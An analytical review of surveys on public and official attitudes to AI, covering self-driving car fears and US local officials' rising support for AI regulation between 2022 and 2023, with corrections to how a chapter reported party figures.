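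Fear of riding in a self-driving car differs from trust in AI because the danger is physical and immediate, and the passenger has to give up control. People can also fear something they believe is safe, as some do with flying. Someone who felt this way about self-driving cars would have to choose between AAA's "afraid" and "trust", although both describe them. In 2024, 9% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, while 41% of American adults trusted AI not to discriminate. Comparing these figures is not very informative, because the questions have almost nothing in common.

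Drivers' attitudes to automation in cars vary with the level of automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a separate yearly survey of about 2,000 people. Respondents watched a video about the levels of automation and then said how much they trusted each level to make a crash less likely. Between 2019 and 2025, trust rose in driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge, but fell in fully self-driving cars. Comfort with self-driving taxis also fell. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in fully self-driving cars, compared with 47% for driver-assistance systems.

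Surveys of all adults had similar results. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). YouGov found that the British were the most wary of the eight countries it surveyed, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars (*How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*).

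Most people answering these questions have never ridden in a driverless car. Bishop reports that among the 5% of Americans who had, four in ten would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The experience may reassure people, but those who were already frightened are also less likely to have tried it.

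## Support for regulation among US local officials

Capstick's chapter reports views on AI regulation only from elected local officials in the United States. It includes no public survey data on whether people want governments to regulate AI, and distrust of AI does not by itself show that they do.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) analyses two surveys by CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls state and local officials for researchers. For each survey, CivicPulse drew a separate random sample from its list of officials with public contact details, limited to places with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in April and May 2022, at least six months before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after it.

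About 57% of respondents were Republicans and 36% Democrats. The places they governed were slightly larger, more Democratic and more educated than the typical US locality. Hatz and colleagues weighted their statistical models to correct for this, but the percentages they published, which the chapter repeats, are unweighted. Officials with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to respond.

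Local officials rarely regulate AI companies. Most local AI policies in the United States cover a government's own use of the technology. But local rules can influence state law, as Seattle's guidelines did in Washington.

### How much support rose

The survey asked officials how far they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government". The share who agreed rose from 55.7% of 524 officials in 2022 to 73.7% of 504 in 2023. Because CivicPulse sampled at random, the ordinary margin of error applies, at least among officials willing to answer. For the difference between the two years, that margin is about 6 points at the 95% confidence level. The 18-point rise is far larger than chance would explain, though the true rise could be anywhere from about 12 to 24 points.

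It is less clear what kind of regulation the officials supported, because the statement does not specify which level of government should regulate, which AI systems, or how strictly. An official who wants a privacy law and one who wants a licence for every powerful model would both agree with it. A tendency to agree with survey statements whatever their content may also have raised the figure in both years, but it would not explain the increase.

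### The party figures

In the chapter's highlights, Capstick gives the total for 2023, then adds that support was stronger among Democrats (79.2%) than Republicans (55.5%). The party figures pool both years, though most readers will take them as figures for 2023 alone.

| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Both years pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 55.7% | 73.7% | 64.5% |
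| Democrats | 74.6% | 84.4% | 79.2% |
| Republicans | 42.7% | 67.9% | 55.5% |
| Gap between the parties, in points | 31.9 | 16.5 | 23.7 |

The numbers in the highlight cannot all be from 2023. That year's sample was 35% Democrats and 59% Republicans. If 79.2% of the Democrats and 55.5% of the Republicans had agreed, overall agreement could not have exceeded about 66%, even if every independent had agreed too.

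The mistake hides the study's most interesting result, that support among Republican officials rose from a minority to a majority within about a year. Even allowing for margins of error of 5 to 6 points, Republican support was below half in 2022 and above half in 2023. Someone who relies on the highlight will think only a slim majority of Republicans were in favour in 2023, when two-thirds were, and will overestimate the gap between the parties by 7 points. The chapter's chart has the correct figures.

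It is less certain that support rose more among Republicans than among Democrats. It rose by 25 percentage points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats, but Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the parties' changes. Democratic support also had less room to rise, since three-quarters of Democrats already agreed in 2022. The share who did not agree fell by a similar proportion in both parties, by 44% among Republicans (from 57.3% to 32.1%) and 39% among Democrats (from 25.4% to 15.6%).

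### Which policies officials favoured

The survey also asked officials whether each of fifteen specific federal policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050, which isn't quite the same as asking whether they want the policy now. These figures pool both survey years.

| Policy | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80.4% | 10.1% |
| Retraining for the unemployed | 76.2% | 9.8% |
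| Rules to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair | 72.5% | 13.0% |
| Stronger antitrust policy | 57.7% | 17.8% |
| Rules on AI in parole and sentencing | 54.7% | 25.1% |
| Bias audits of AI used in hiring and promotion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| Stronger social safety net | 46.4% | 29.0% |
| Federal rules on local governments' use of AI | 45.6% | 31.7% |
| Subsidies for semiconductors and AI hardware | 44.4% | 28.2% |
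| Higher corporate income taxes | 42.9% | 26.6% |
| Tax on companies' use of robots | 42.4% | 35.3% |
| Immigration reform for AI developers | 39.1% | 26.8% |
| Ban on facial recognition by police | 34.2% | 39.8% |
| Wage subsidies where wages decline | 33.9% | 39.0% |
| Universal basic income | 24.6% | 58.3% |

Each official saw five of the fifteen policies, chosen at random, so each row is based on roughly 340 answers and has a margin of error of about 5 points. Data privacy's lead over retraining and the narrow majorities for sentencing rules and bias audits could be due to chance. Capstick gives support for wage subsidies as 32.9% in the highlights and 33.9% in the text and chart. The second figure must be right, because it makes the three possible answers add up to 100%.

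Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was the only policy that a majority of officials opposed. Opponents of the facial recognition ban narrowly outnumbered supporters, and a quarter of officials were neutral.

Officials were divided by party. Hatz and colleagues found that Republicans were significantly less supportive of thirteen of the fifteen policies, all except data privacy and the facial recognition ban. On a five-point scale, the estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 1.7 points for universal basic income and 0.6 for retraining. Capstick's highlight refers to "sharp divides" among officials, but its figures only show that some policies were more popular than others.

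Support for the individual policies did not change significantly between 2022 and 2023, even though support for regulation in general rose sharply. Officials may have become more convinced that AI needs rules without settling on which ones. But only about 170 officials a year judged each policy, while everyone answered the general question, so a change of less than about 10 points in support for a policy would be hard to detect.

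### What officials expected, and how prepared they felt

The chapter leaves out the officials' expectations about AI's effects, which help explain their views on regulation. Over both years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 48% expected fewer jobs in their community, while 62% expected it to speed up innovation. Democrats and Republicans differed much less on these questions than on policy, so they seem to disagree more about what the government should do than about whether AI is risky.

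Only 29.8% of officials felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 34.3% thought their local government would likely have to make any in the next few years. The share expecting such decisions rose from 32.2% in 2022 to 36.6% in 2023, which Capstick says "reflects the impact of major AI developments, such as the launch of ChatGPT". The margin of error for that difference is about 6 points, so the share may not have changed. Capstick also reports that confidence grew slightly among officials of both parties, but this may also be sampling error, since the increase among Republicans was from 31.2% to 31.8%.

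### Whether ChatGPT caused the change

Support for regulation did rise, and Capstick writes that ChatGPT "appears to have played a key role", which fits the timing. But nervousness about AI also jumped in the Ipsos surveys between late 2021 and mid-2023, so local officials may simply have been part of a wider change in mood.

Hatz and colleagues write that they cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT between the two surveys. The same period saw the release of the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and of OpenAI's more capable model GPT-4. State legislators were also introducing far more AI bills, which could have made regulation seem more normal to officials who had never considered it. President Biden's executive order on AI cannot have contributed, because it came in October 2023, after the second survey.

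The evidence is mixed on whether officials became more pessimistic about AI, as would be expected if ChatGPT had increased their support for regulation by frightening them. Their expectations about specific effects, such as surveillance, jobs and misinformation, showed no statistically significant change. However, the share expecting AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, according to the January 2025 version of the study, which the chapter used. This rise is harder to interpret because the question also served as the outcome of an experiment within the survey.

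ChatGPT and the attention it drew to AI are probably the main cause, since no other event in those months reached as many people. This judgement is based on the wider history, however, and the survey of officials would look much the same if new AI products as a whole had been the cause.

### What later surveys found

The American public also leans toward regulation. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index includes a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which asked people in all 50 states about federal regulation of AI. 41% thought it would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were not sure. Democrats (45%) and Republicans (40%) were similarly likely to think it would not go far enough. The question offered both directions, so a tendency to agree with survey statements could not have produced the result.

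According to the Miami Herald, nearly two-thirds of respondents to a later Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The survey came out about six months before the November 2026 midterm elections. It asked about what the government had already done, whereas the 41% figure came from a question about what the government would do, so the difference does not show that demand for regulation grew.

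People can want more AI regulation and still doubt their government's ability to regulate. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. Pew found more trust when it asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, with 44% of Americans saying they did and 47% saying they did not. Someone who wants strict rules but expects Congress to write weak ones would say that regulation will not go far enough and that they don't trust the government with it.

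Outside the United States there is clear support for at least one rule. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. Another survey, by Ipsos and Google, seems to show less support for regulation, with 58% preferring to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and 41% preferring to protect affected industries through regulation. But the choice was lopsided, because people who want AI regulated for safety or privacy had no option that fitted their view.

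A survey of state legislators helps explain how officials can agree on regulation but divide over laws. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports responses from 129 legislators in 44 states, collected in late 2021 and early 2022. The response rate was about 2%, so the percentages are rough. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom favoured less formal oversight.

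The same pattern appeared in legislation. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify job candidates and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the room for bipartisan laws has shrunk since 2022. This is consistent with the narrower party gap among local officials in 2023, because officials can agree that the government should regulate AI without supporting any particular law.

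By 2026, officials also disagreed about which level of government should regulate AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite a warning from President Trump not to, while Congress had stalled. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) covers a poll of 40 state legislators in which 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation. Republicans preferred state to federal regulation by 40% to 28%, and only 8% of them, probably two people in a poll of this size, wanted no regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, though the word "reasonable" probably made people more likely to agree.

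Jordan (2026) reports in the National League of Cities article *How NLC’s AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* that 96% of mayors were interested in using AI, but only 9% of local governments had formal policies on their own use of it. Among local governments' technology leaders, 38% said their organisations were not prepared to use AI safely and effectively.
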